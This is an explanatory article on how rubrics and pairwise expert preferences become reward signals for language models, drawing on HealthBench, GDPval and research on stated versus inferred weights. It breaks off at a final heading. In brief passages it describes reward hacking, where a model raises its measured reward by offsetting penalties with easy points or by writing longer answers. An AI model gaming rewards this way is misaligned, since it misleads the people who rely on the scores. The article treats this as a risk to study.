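# What Rubrics and Pairwise Preferences Each Capture of Expert Judgment

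## What are rubrics and pairwise preferences, and how does each become a training signal?

Rubrics and pairwise preferences are two ways of recording an expert's judgment. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, usually weighted, for scoring one piece of work. The marker judges each criterion met or not met, or gives partial credit. A pairwise preference is a judgment that one of two pieces of work is better, with no reason recorded. Teachers, examiners and psychologists used both methods long before language models existed, and AI developers now use them to evaluate and train models.

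This kind of training uses reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, each answer receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. A program can compute the reward for code by running tests. No program can check a doctor's advice that way, and there are too many answers for experts to grade by hand. Each training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) produced about 150,000 answers (300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt). Developers therefore collect a smaller amount of expert judgment in advance and use it to build an automatic scorer.

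An expert who compares two answers makes a holistic judgment, meaning they judge each answer as a whole rather than combining separate scores. A single overall mark out of ten is also holistic. Holistic judgments can draw on tacit knowledge, which experts can apply reliably but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, while a rubric contains only what someone has written down.

### From a rubric to a reward

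The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models by four properties. The criteria are in plain language, they have an explicit structure, they divide quality into independent units, and a marker can check each one separately. Some rubrics grade a few broad dimensions, such as accuracy or style. Others, including most of the medical rubrics discussed here, break quality down into small yes-or-no statements.

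Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) is safe to take in a day, and a physician writes four criteria for the reply, using the format of real medical rubrics.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum dose | +5 | met | met |
| Warns about liver damage | +3 | not met | met |
| Asks about other medicines | +2 | met | not met |
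| Recommends an unsafe combination | −4 | not met | met |
| Score | | 7/10 | 4/10 |

Answer A earns 5 + 2 = 7 of the 10 available points. Answer B earns 8 points for the dose and the liver warning, but it also tells the patient to add a cold remedy that contains the same drug, and the penalty brings it down to 4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the general rule:

$$R(x,y)=\max\left(0,\;\min\left(1,\;\frac{w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\cdots+w_ns_n}{W_{+}}\right)\right)$$

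Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $W_{+}$ is the total of the positive points. $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, where "meeting" a criterion with negative points means committing the fault it describes. Dividing by $W_{+}$ puts long and short rubrics on one scale. The denominator excludes negative points because including the −4 would lower the total to 6 and give Answer A a score of 7/6, more than full marks.

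The outer "max" and "min" clip the reward to between 0 and 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through a case from a medical benchmark in which a haemophilia patient keeps bleeding and losing blood pressure. The chatbot's answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but never tells the clinician to call for help. It misses the 10 points for that instruction, and a separate criterion deducts 10 more for the same omission. It also misses 8 points for dosing. The total is −3 out of 25, which clipping turns into 0. An answer that scored −20 would also get 0, so during training the clipped reward does not distinguish a poor answer from a much more dangerous one.

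*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no negative weights. It words each pitfall as something to achieve, for instance that the response avoids misinformation, and divides the score by the sum of all the weights. This changes the rewards. If the fourth criterion in the example becomes "avoids unsafe combinations" with a weight of +4, Answer A gets 11/14, or 0.79, and Answer B gets 8/14, or 0.57. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, and a blank reply gets 4/14 because it recommends no unsafe combinations.

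In training, a language model called an LLM judge applies the rubric or compares two answers in place of a person. To apply a rubric, the judge usually receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and assesses the answer on that criterion alone.

The resulting score depends on which criteria the rubric includes and whether the judge applies them correctly. Answer A never mentions the liver. This is an error of omission, meaning that the answer leaves out something important, and it lowers the score by 3 because the physician wrote a criterion for it. If the patient had mentioned heavy drinking, that would affect the safe dose, but no item covers alcohol. This is a missing criterion, a quality or fault that matters but that no rubric item names, so it does not affect the score. A verifier failure occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. For example,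 if Answer B ended with "tell your doctor what else you take", a careless judge might count that as asking about other medicines and award 2 points.

For their medical experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 prompts. The model worked from reference answers, so expert judgment entered only indirectly. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them against the rubric. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If Answers A and B were the whole group, the average would be 0.55, and the algorithm would make answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely.

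In another version, the judge sees the complete rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Developers then don't have to choose exact weights, but they can't see how the judge combined the criteria.

A weighted sum also lets points earned on one criterion offset points lost on another. Answer B recommends something dangerous and still finishes with 4 points, and with a longer rubric it would have more chances to make up the points it lost. This is one way reward hacking can happen, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from the quality it was meant to measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a case of it in medical training.

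### From comparisons to a reward

The same physician could instead read both answers and choose A without using a rubric, which records only that A was preferred to B. That preference cannot serve as a reward by itself, because training produces new answers that no expert has compared with anything, and each one must be given a numerical score.

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It turns pairwise preferences into one hidden quality score per item, on the assumption that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

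$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A's score is 0.8 above B's, then $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and the chance that an expert prefers A is 1/1.45, or 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The formula also works in reverse, from choices to scores. If 69 out of 100 physicians prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(69/31), or 0.8. If all 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap grows without limit, so the calculation needs something to keep it finite, such as a penalty on extreme scores. Only the gaps between preference scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A preference score of 1.8 therefore means nothing on its own, whereas a rubric score of 0.7 is a share of a known total. The preference gap of 0.8 also can't be compared with the rubric gap of 0.3, because the two scales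 are unrelated.

With many items and many judges, statisticians look for the set of scores that makes the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood). Scale AI's *Methodology* uses this procedure to rank language models. People compare two models' responses to the same prompt, a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and fitting these results gives each model one score. Assessment researchers use the term "comparative judgment" for building a ranking from many pairwise preferences.

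A ranking covers only the items that people compared. For training, developers need a reward model, which is a model that scores answers so that another model can be trained to score higher. They commonly take a language model, replace its usual output with a single number, and show it a question $x$ with the answer that the expert chose, $y_w$, and the answer that the expert rejected, $y_l$. They then adjust the model to reduce this quantity:

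$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

This is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability of the expert's actual choice. Unexpected choices move the scores more than expected ones. For example, if the reward model scores A 0.8 higher than B, the probability that the expert chooses A is 0.69. If the expert does choose A, the adjustment is proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the expert chooses B, it is proportional to 0.69 and runs in the opposite direction.

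After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score an answer that no expert has read. Training then proceeds much as it does with a rubric. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm reinforces the higher-scoring answers. Gunjal and colleagues object that preference-based reward models need many comparisons and tend to rely on surface features such as length, formatting and the habits of particular annotators. A model can hack this reward as well, for example by writing longer answers.

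### Where the two methods came from

Pairwise comparison has a longer mathematical history than rubrics. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. He assumed that an item's apparent quality varies at random each time someone views it, so how often one item beats another can be used to estimate the difference in their quality. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula to rank players in chess tournaments. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry derived it independently in 1952, using a logistic curve where Thurstone had used a normal one. Elo ratings in chess use the same logistic curve, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 0.8 in Bradley–Terry scores is about 139 Elo points.

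The formula came into AI training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind fitted a reward model to people's choices between short video clips and used it to train game-playing and simulated robotic agents. In 2022, OpenAI applied the approach to instruction-following language models. Chen and colleagues credit that work with showing that supervision by preferences was effective.

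Rubrics came from educational measurement. According to Chen and colleagues, AI researchers up to 2023 used explicit criteria mainly to evaluate models, then began using them to guide training over the next year or so. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning had produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the result. Rubric rewards became common in 2025 as a way to seek similar gains in fields without such a check. Gunjal and colleagues point out that their formula also covers the verifiable case, as a rubric whose only criterion, with weight 1, is that the answer matches the known solution.

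### HealthBench and GDPval

Two benchmarks that OpenAI released in 2025 show how experts supply each kind of judgment. Both test finished models, but they contain the same kinds of judgments that developers train on.

HealthBench uses rubrics to grade the next reply a model writes in each of 5,000 conversations. According to *MoveBench* (2026), earlier medical benchmarks mostly used exam questions or tests of reading biomedical literature. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version of the test, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and the rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria. Of these, 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% communication quality. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

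Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 AI-written search summaries from Google. These rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary and a range of 2 to 48. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. About 6,000 were consensus criteria, which come from a set of 34 that physicians had agreed on and that recur across conversations.

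An LLM judge marks the criteria one at a time, so grading a single reply can take 10 to 20 separate calls to the judge. The benchmark includes 29,511 published model responses that physicians marked against the consensus criteria, with 60,896 verdicts in all. Anyone can run a new judge over the same responses and compare its verdicts with the physicians'.

Descriptions of the scoring differ in how they handle negative scores. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues clips each reply's score at zero, whereas Inspect Evals lets a single reply's score go negative and clips only the final average. A few harmful replies therefore lower a model's final score more under the Inspect Evals rule.

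A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask at work rather than general health conversations. Its makers selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties, according to *MDIA* (2026). Its standard score adjusts for length, since longer replies can sway automated marking, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes. Preference rankings have needed similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a Bradley–Terry ranking that adjusts for response length, formatting and loading time.

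*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses head-to-head comparison as its main measure because its tasks are hard to grade automatically and because graders also weigh matters such as structure, style and aesthetics. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience drew the 1,320 tasks, which span 44 occupations, from their own work. The tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, take a professional about seven hours on average. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, which limits what it can show about that kind of knowledge.

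For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation received the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists the possible verdicts on the AI's work as "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human's. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professional.

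GDPval's headline figure uses only the winner of each comparison, but its grading involved more than pairwise preferences. Graders also wrote detailed justifications for their choices, which the team used to study why models lost. OpenAI says the task writers drew up scoring rubrics to make the grading more consistent.

These comparisons took over an hour each on average, and the team collected nine per task for every model, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. A new model needs new comparisons, whereas physicians write a HealthBench criterion once and an LLM judge can apply it to any number of models. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained an automated grader to predict which work the experts would prefer. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Even a grader that matched the human rate would disagree with experts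 on many comparisons. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an off-the-shelf language model as the judge on GDPval tasks and found that it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, a sample too small to rank it against the trained grader.

Both benchmarks remain in use in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes HealthBench results for the company's current flagship model. OpenAI corrected these results on September 22 after finding a misconfigured test. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of language models makes the GDPval-AA comparisons, and the results become Elo ratings. These ratings therefore do not directly record expert judgment, even though experts wrote the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6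 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the panel would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time.

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that combines both kinds of judgment into one score. Language models check each submission against yes-or-no criteria and compare pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation. To combine the results, the company converts the rubric results into synthetic head-to-head matches and fits Elo ratings to those as well as to the pairwise comparisons.

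## What information does each kind of judgment keep, and what does it lose?

Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase rubric results into synthetic head-to-head matches. This works because two answers scored on the same rubric can be compared to see which scored higher. The reverse conversion isn't possible, because knowing only that an expert chose one answer doesn't reveal which criteria it met.

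Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that criterion-by-criterion marks record more information than preferences do. In their example, a rubric has one criterion for the correct final answer and another for the supporting reasoning. If a response reaches the right answer with no reasoning behind it, the marks show this, while a preference shows only whether the response ranked above another one.

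The PointRubric dataset lets us count what a preference leaves out. Each question has six yes-or-no criteria, two worth 3 points and four worth 1. An answer can meet or miss these criteria in $2^6 = 64$ ways, so a pair of answers has 4,096 possible combinations. Answer A outscores Answer B in 1,806 of them, and knowing only that A won doesn't tell us which one occurred. The total score also loses information, since 12 different patterns add up to 5 out of 10.

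To build their dataset, Xie and colleagues started with OpenRubrics, which has rubrics and pairwise preferences but no marks for individual criteria. They could not derive those marks from the preferences, so they generated new answers and had GPT-4o judge each answer on each criterion, for a total of 25,008 judgments.

Criterion marks also let an expert correct a score later. Suppose the physician in the paracetamol example adds four one-point criteria about tone and layout, and only Answer B, which recommends the unsafe combination, meets them. B now outscores A by 8 points to 7. The physician can see where B's points came from, raise the penalty for unsafe combinations from 4 to 10, and recompute the scores without anyone rereading the answers. B then drops to 2 points.

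### What a rubric-derived preference leaves out

The argument holds for preferences calculated from the rubric, but an expert who reads both answers may reach a different verdict for a reason the marks don't record. Suppose Answers A and C get the same marks on every paracetamol criterion, but A opens with the dose and C gives it after six paragraphs about the drug's history. Suppose also that every physician prefers A. The two answers would still get the same score under any set of weights. The rubric could separate them only if someone thought of a new criterion and added it.

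Ties like this are common in PointRubric. For 486 of the 1,042 questions, a small model that had not seen the rubric wrote an answer that earned full marks, the same score as an answer GPT-4o had written specifically to satisfy the rubric. The marks don't record which of the two answers readers would prefer, if either.

A requirement can also get lost when the rubric is written. GPT-4o condensed longer rubrics so that every PointRubric question had six criteria, and the team checked 50 of the results. Three had lost part of the original intent. One of these, for a browser game in the style of *Rocket League*, no longer had a criterion for the game's core mechanics, so no criterion directly covered whether they worked.

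Rubric marks show which of the listed qualities an answer has. An expert's preference between two answers can reflect qualities that the rubric doesn't list, but it doesn't identify them.

A preference derived from criterion marks loses detail, but it also loses some of the errors in those marks. When Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marks on 100 answers by hand, they agreed with 90.9% of the criterion marks, weighted by points, and with 96.0% of the resulting preferences. Their disagreements were mostly about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, and a wrong mark on one of those often doesn't change which answer wins. PointRubric also contains many deliberately good and bad answers, which makes it easier to agree on the winner.

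### Stated weights and inferred weights

Most answers meet some criteria and miss others. Answer A asks about other medicines but omits the liver warning, and an answer that does the reverse might be better or worse. A rubric's author decides which is better by assigning weights, here 3 points for the warning and 2 for the question. Preferences don't include weights, but a statistician can infer them from the preferences if someone has also marked the answers on the criteria.

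Take two answers that are alike except that one meets only criterion 1 and the other meets only criterion 2. If experts choose the answer that meets criterion 1 in 73% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference between the two weights:

$$\beta_1-\beta_2=\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1$$

Weights of 2 and 1 fit this result, and so do 6 and 5. Comparing an answer that meets both criteria with one that meets only criterion 2 can distinguish between these pairs of weights, because the gap in quality is then $\beta_1$ alone. If experts choose the answer that meets both criteria 88% of the time, $\beta_1$ is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and $\beta_2$ is about 1, so criterion 1 counts for about twice as much as criterion 2.

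With more criteria, the statistician fits all the weights at once by logistic regression:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1d_1+\beta_2d_2+\cdots+\beta_nd_n)}}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if only A meets criterion $i$, −1 if only B meets it, and 0 if both or neither do. When $d_i$ is 0, the pair provides no direct evidence about the weight of criterion $i$. If two criteria always appear together, the regression cannot estimate their weights separately.

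The size of the inferred weights also depends on how consistently the experts choose. If they chose more erratically, the 73% would move toward 50% and every weight would shrink, though the ratios between the weights could stay the same. Pooling the choices also hides disagreement, because 73% could mean that every expert leans mildly toward criterion 1, or that 73 of 100 experts always put it first and the other 27 never do.

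*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applies this kind of regression to chatbot replies. The researchers asked 87 people to compare two replies to their own past queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They described each pair by 12 features, such as the relevance of the memories and the difference in length, and fitted a weight to each. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, the fitted model correctly predicted the choices of people outside its training data 72.8% of the time. A language model given the criteria and left to weigh them itself was correct 59.6% of the time, and always guessing the reply without memories would have been correct 55.0% of the time.

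The number of headings had the largest weight in the regression, followed by length. Other things equal, a lead of one standard deviation in headings would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to 66%. Few people would write a rubric that awards points for headings. The regression can't show whether these readers valued headings or something that came with them, such as clearer organization. The readers also weren't fully consistent. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they chose the same side in 51.

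### How well do people know their own weights?

Psychologists have compared stated and inferred weights since at least the 1960s. In a policy-capturing study, researchers show a person many cases in which several factors vary. They then fit a regression to the person's judgments and compare the fitted weights with the weights the person reports.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) inferred the weight that family doctors near Plymouth, England, gave to different factors when deciding whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each doctor read 130 imaginary cases, described by 13 factors, and rated how likely they were to prescribe the drug. Afterwards, the doctors rated how much each factor had influenced them. They rated single cases rather than comparing pairs, but the same logic can be used to infer weights from pairwise preferences.

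| Factor | Doctors who reported that it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions showed a significant effect in that direction (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |

The doctors gave family history and diabetes the same median importance, 7 out of 10, but diabetes affected far more of their decisions. Counting significant effects exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a small real effect can fail to reach significance in 130 cases. But the average fitted weight for family history was only 0.06, compared with 0.38 for cholesterol. The doctors were more reliable about what they had ignored, since the factors they reported not using usually had little or no influence.

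A rubric by these doctors would probably include family history, and it might be a better guide to treatment than their own decisions. Family history is a real risk factor, and Evans and colleagues suspect that the doctors knew this but could not weigh so many factors at once. The weights fitted to their decisions also reflect attitudes that a medical school might not want to pass on. Eleven of the 33 doctors were significantly less likely to treat smokers, and some doctors questioned why they should help people who would not help themselves. Inferred weights therefore show which factors influenced the experts' decisions, but they can miss factors that the experts know should count and could state in a rubric.

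*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests that the mismatch may arise because doctors know what they pay attention to but not how much it changes their decisions. In one experiment, 30 family doctors chose which information to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. The factors they looked at resembled the ones they rated as influential, but not the ones that the regression found to be influential. In another experiment, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They did no better with the policies they had stated than with the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions.

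Other evidence is more favourable to stated weights. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed the early research and rejected the view that stated and fitted weights seriously disagree. They argued that researchers should compare the evaluations the weights produce, because two different sets of weights can rank cases almost identically. In one study they describe, people judged graduate school applicants on seven attributes. Stated weights explained an average of 53% of the variation in the judges' own overall ratings, compared with 66% for fitted weights and 39% for equal weights.

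Experience may widen the gap between stated and fitted weights. John and Edwards report a study of how people evaluate shares, in which students' average stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.79 and professional stockbrokers' correlated at only 0.34. The original researchers suggested that the brokers had come to judge more or less automatically. But in another study that John and Edwards review, job applicants' stated weights gave the top score to the job the applicant eventually took in 18 of 30 cases, while fitted weights did so in 9. Both studies were small, and in the second, many jobs were gone before an applicant could get an interview, so the job taken reflected chance as well as preference.

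According to John and Edwards, almost any positive weights give similar rankings when good qualities tend to occur together. The choice of weights matters when each option is better than its rivals in some respect. A rubric with badly chosen weights may therefore separate strong answers from weak ones but misrank good answers that have different strengths.

Two recent studies of ordinary people seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films, described by nine attributes. The weights participants said they gave the attributes were then compared with weights fitted to their choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two housing studies and 0.57 for films, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.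 About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose among hypothetical schools and found average correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices. The two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of decisions. Even for simulated people with perfect self-knowledge, the average correlation was only 0.79, because 14 choices are too few to recover seven weights exactly.

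Part of the difference comes from what each team measured. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine stated weights with that person's nine fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and checked whether the people who claimed to weigh it most heavily actually did, which is a harder test if most people have similar priorities. The choice of statistical model matters too. Morris and colleagues criticize older studies for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes, which only 40% of their participants did. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight studies as comparing two reconstructions, one from a person's decisions and one from their self-report, so a mismatch can come from an error in either.

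This evidence supports using the weights experts state in a rubric as a reasonable first approximation, generally better than weighting every criterion equally. It gives less reason to trust fine distinctions, such as 5 points for one criterion and 4 for another. The studies of doctors also suggest that experts will list some criteria that have little effect on their own decisions. None of these studies asked experts to write a rubric for language-model answers, so it is uncertain how much such rubrics would differ from the experts' actual judgments.

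### Order and absolute level

A rubric can also show that both answers are bad. Suppose two new replies to the paracetamol question both give a dangerous dose. One asks about other medicines and scores 2 out of 10, and the other meets no criteria and scores 0. A physician asked to choose would pick the one that scores 2, and the record would look the same as if both replies had been excellent. An interface can add a "both are bad" button, but then the physician is making an absolute judgment as well as a comparison.

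Bradley–Terry scores computed from preferences still don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms, because only the gaps between scores have meaning. Suppose one panel of doctors compares a set of 20 answers, another panel compares a second set of 20, and the best answer in each set scores 1.5. The scores don't show which of the two is better, or whether either is safe. If the sets share an answer that scores 0.5 in the first and −0.7 in the second, a statistician can align them by adding 1.2 to every score in the second set. This works only if both panels judge by similar standards and with similar consistency. Several shared answers would give a more reliable adjustment than one.

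Reward models have the same limit because they usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question. Those comparisons do not determine whether an answer that scores 2 on a heart question is better than one that scores 1 on a skin question. Training by GRPO largely avoids the problem, because it only compares answers to the same question. The lack of an absolute measure of quality matters more to a hospital deciding whether an answer is good enough to show a patient. GDPval's win rates show how a model compares with a human professional, but not whether the work of either is acceptable.

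A rubric score has a fixed zero, but its meaning depends on how demanding the criteria are. In PointRubric, the small model's answers, written without seeing the rubric, averaged 8.47 out of 10, which could mean that they were very good or that the criteria were easy to meet. Once two models meet nearly every criterion, the rubric can no longer distinguish them, but experts can still choose between their answers.

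## Do experts recognize quality that they cannot write down?

When an expert's preference reflects a quality that the rubric doesn't list, the rubric's author may have overlooked it, and a better rubric would include it. Some philosophers and education researchers make a stronger claim, that experts recognize qualities no list of criteria could capture. If they are right, longer rubrics will not be enough, and developers will also need holistic judgments.

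*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) divides preference into what a program can check, what a written criterion can express, and what remains tacit. It cites research from several fields in which experts agree but cannot say what criteria they share. Scientific reviewers apply criteria that nobody gave them, then use the official criteria to justify a judgment they have already made. Some judges describe deciding by hunch and working out the reasoning afterwards. These accounts show that experts often don't state their criteria, but they don't show that experts would be unable to state them.

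### The case against a complete list

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." His main example is that we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how we recognize it. Witnesses could often put together a good likeness from police pictures of noses, mouths and other features, but Polanyi noted that they still could not explain how they matched a picture to their memory. An expert who compares two answers is in a similar position, because they can choose the better one without describing how they recognized it.

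Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on the parts of something while paying attention to the whole. A pianist who concentrates on individual finger movements may be unable to keep playing. Polanyi accepted that we can often study and name the parts, but argued that listing them does not replace the skill of putting them together, just as knowing thoroughly how a car works is not enough to drive one. On this view, a physician could list everything that matters in a medical reply and still be unable to say how those things combine to make a good one.

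The education researcher Royce Sadler made a more specific argument about university grading in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). He argues that far more qualities can matter in a complex piece of work than any usable rubric could hold, so teachers must select some before they see the work. A marker may then read an essay whose main strength is not on the list. Ignoring that strength gives the essay the wrong grade, but counting it breaks the agreement with students about how teachers would grade their work.

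The criteria also overlap, so an essay that wanders may lose marks for structure, coherence and clarity even though it has only one fault. The wording of a criterion doesn't settle how to apply it. Two markers can agree that an essay should be persuasive but disagree about whether it is, and they would have to interpret a longer definition too.

Finally, the marks on separate criteria may not add up to the grade the work seems to deserve. Teachers find that some essays they consider outstanding get middling marks on the criteria, while others do well on every criterion but are unremarkable as a whole. Sadler concludes that rewriting the criteria won't solve this, because a judgment of the whole is not a sum of judgments about its parts.

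Rubric authors can answer some of these objections. They can add a missing quality once someone notices it, and HealthBench reduces the problem by using criteria written for each conversation. They can merge overlapping criteria and replace the sum with another rule, such as giving zero to any reply that recommends an unsafe combination of drugs. The difficulty of interpretation is harder to remove, but it varies a great deal between criteria. A marker has little to interpret in "gives the correct maximum dose" and much more in "explains the risk in a way this patient will understand". Sadler's argument is therefore strongest for work such as essays, where many of the important qualities require more interpretation.

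### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

Experts may also be wrong about which qualities they respond to. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

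Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. They cited studies in which people's explanations resembled the guesses of outsiders who had not made the judgment. An expert's rubric could likewise reflect the profession's accepted view of good work more than the expert's own decisions. The family doctors who said they gave weight to family history, but mostly did not, fit this description.

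The stockings study also shows that an unstated influence isn't always expertise. Position affected the shoppers' choices but had nothing to do with quality. A reward model trained on their preferences would learn to favour whatever was on the right, and a rubric would leave position out because nobody would think to include it. The shoppers were also choosing between identical goods, so they had no real difference to report. When options do differ, people can describe their priorities fairly well, as the participants choosing homes did in the study by Morris and colleagues.

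### Criteria that change during grading

Some criteria become clear only after people start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), researchers watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes.

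Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The researchers called these changes "criteria drift". They described a circular problem in which participants needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were.

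Two participants interpreted a criterion banning hashtags differently, but this became clear only when they applied it to examples. One thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not list Nike at all. The other wanted the model to list Nike without the hash symbol. Both received the same check, which looked only for the symbol, and it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

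This is good evidence that a rubric written before its author has seen any answers will be incomplete. It is weaker evidence for knowledge that cannot be put into words, because the participants stated their new criteria within minutes. Some of the changes may not have been improvements. The participants who stopped requiring every entity to be a proper noun may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model produced. The nine participants were also software engineers and others who build AI products, and the task needed no specialist knowledge.

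A later study involved specialists but found less change. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online guidance, then held three workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts revised the draft and checked an LLM judge's scores against the chatbot's replies. When they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, refined the scales and added context.

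These edits were minor, and the experts made no major structural changes after trying the chatbot themselves. The draft may already have covered what mattered to them, but they also had only 90 minutes and could not see how rewording a criterion changed the judge's scores. One expert asked to see the criteria beforehand, saying it took time to connect them to work experience. Another wanted to edit a criterion and watch the scores change. With more time and better tools, experts might therefore be able to express some of the knowledge that looks tacit.

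Experts' ratings can also change while their criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea both times without telling them. Its two overall ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the team could confidently call it a real change of opinion. Yet the importance the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not shift detectably.

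Zhang and colleagues also found that a researcher's overall rating of an idea closely followed a score calculated from their ratings of it on the eight qualities, weighted by how important they said each quality was. This counts against the view that experts judge mainly by something they can't name. But this test is lenient, because the same person gave both the overall rating and the eight separate ones. Someone who liked an idea for an unstated reason might have rated it higher on everything.

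Relying on intuition can also make grading worse. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) assessed chatbot answers over several rounds and often confused the criteria or merged them into a general impression. In one case, they valued apparent effort and length more than factual accuracy. To show that holistic judgments contain knowledge, researchers need evidence that experts depart from the written criteria in a consistent way.

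### Ten materials scientists and a formula

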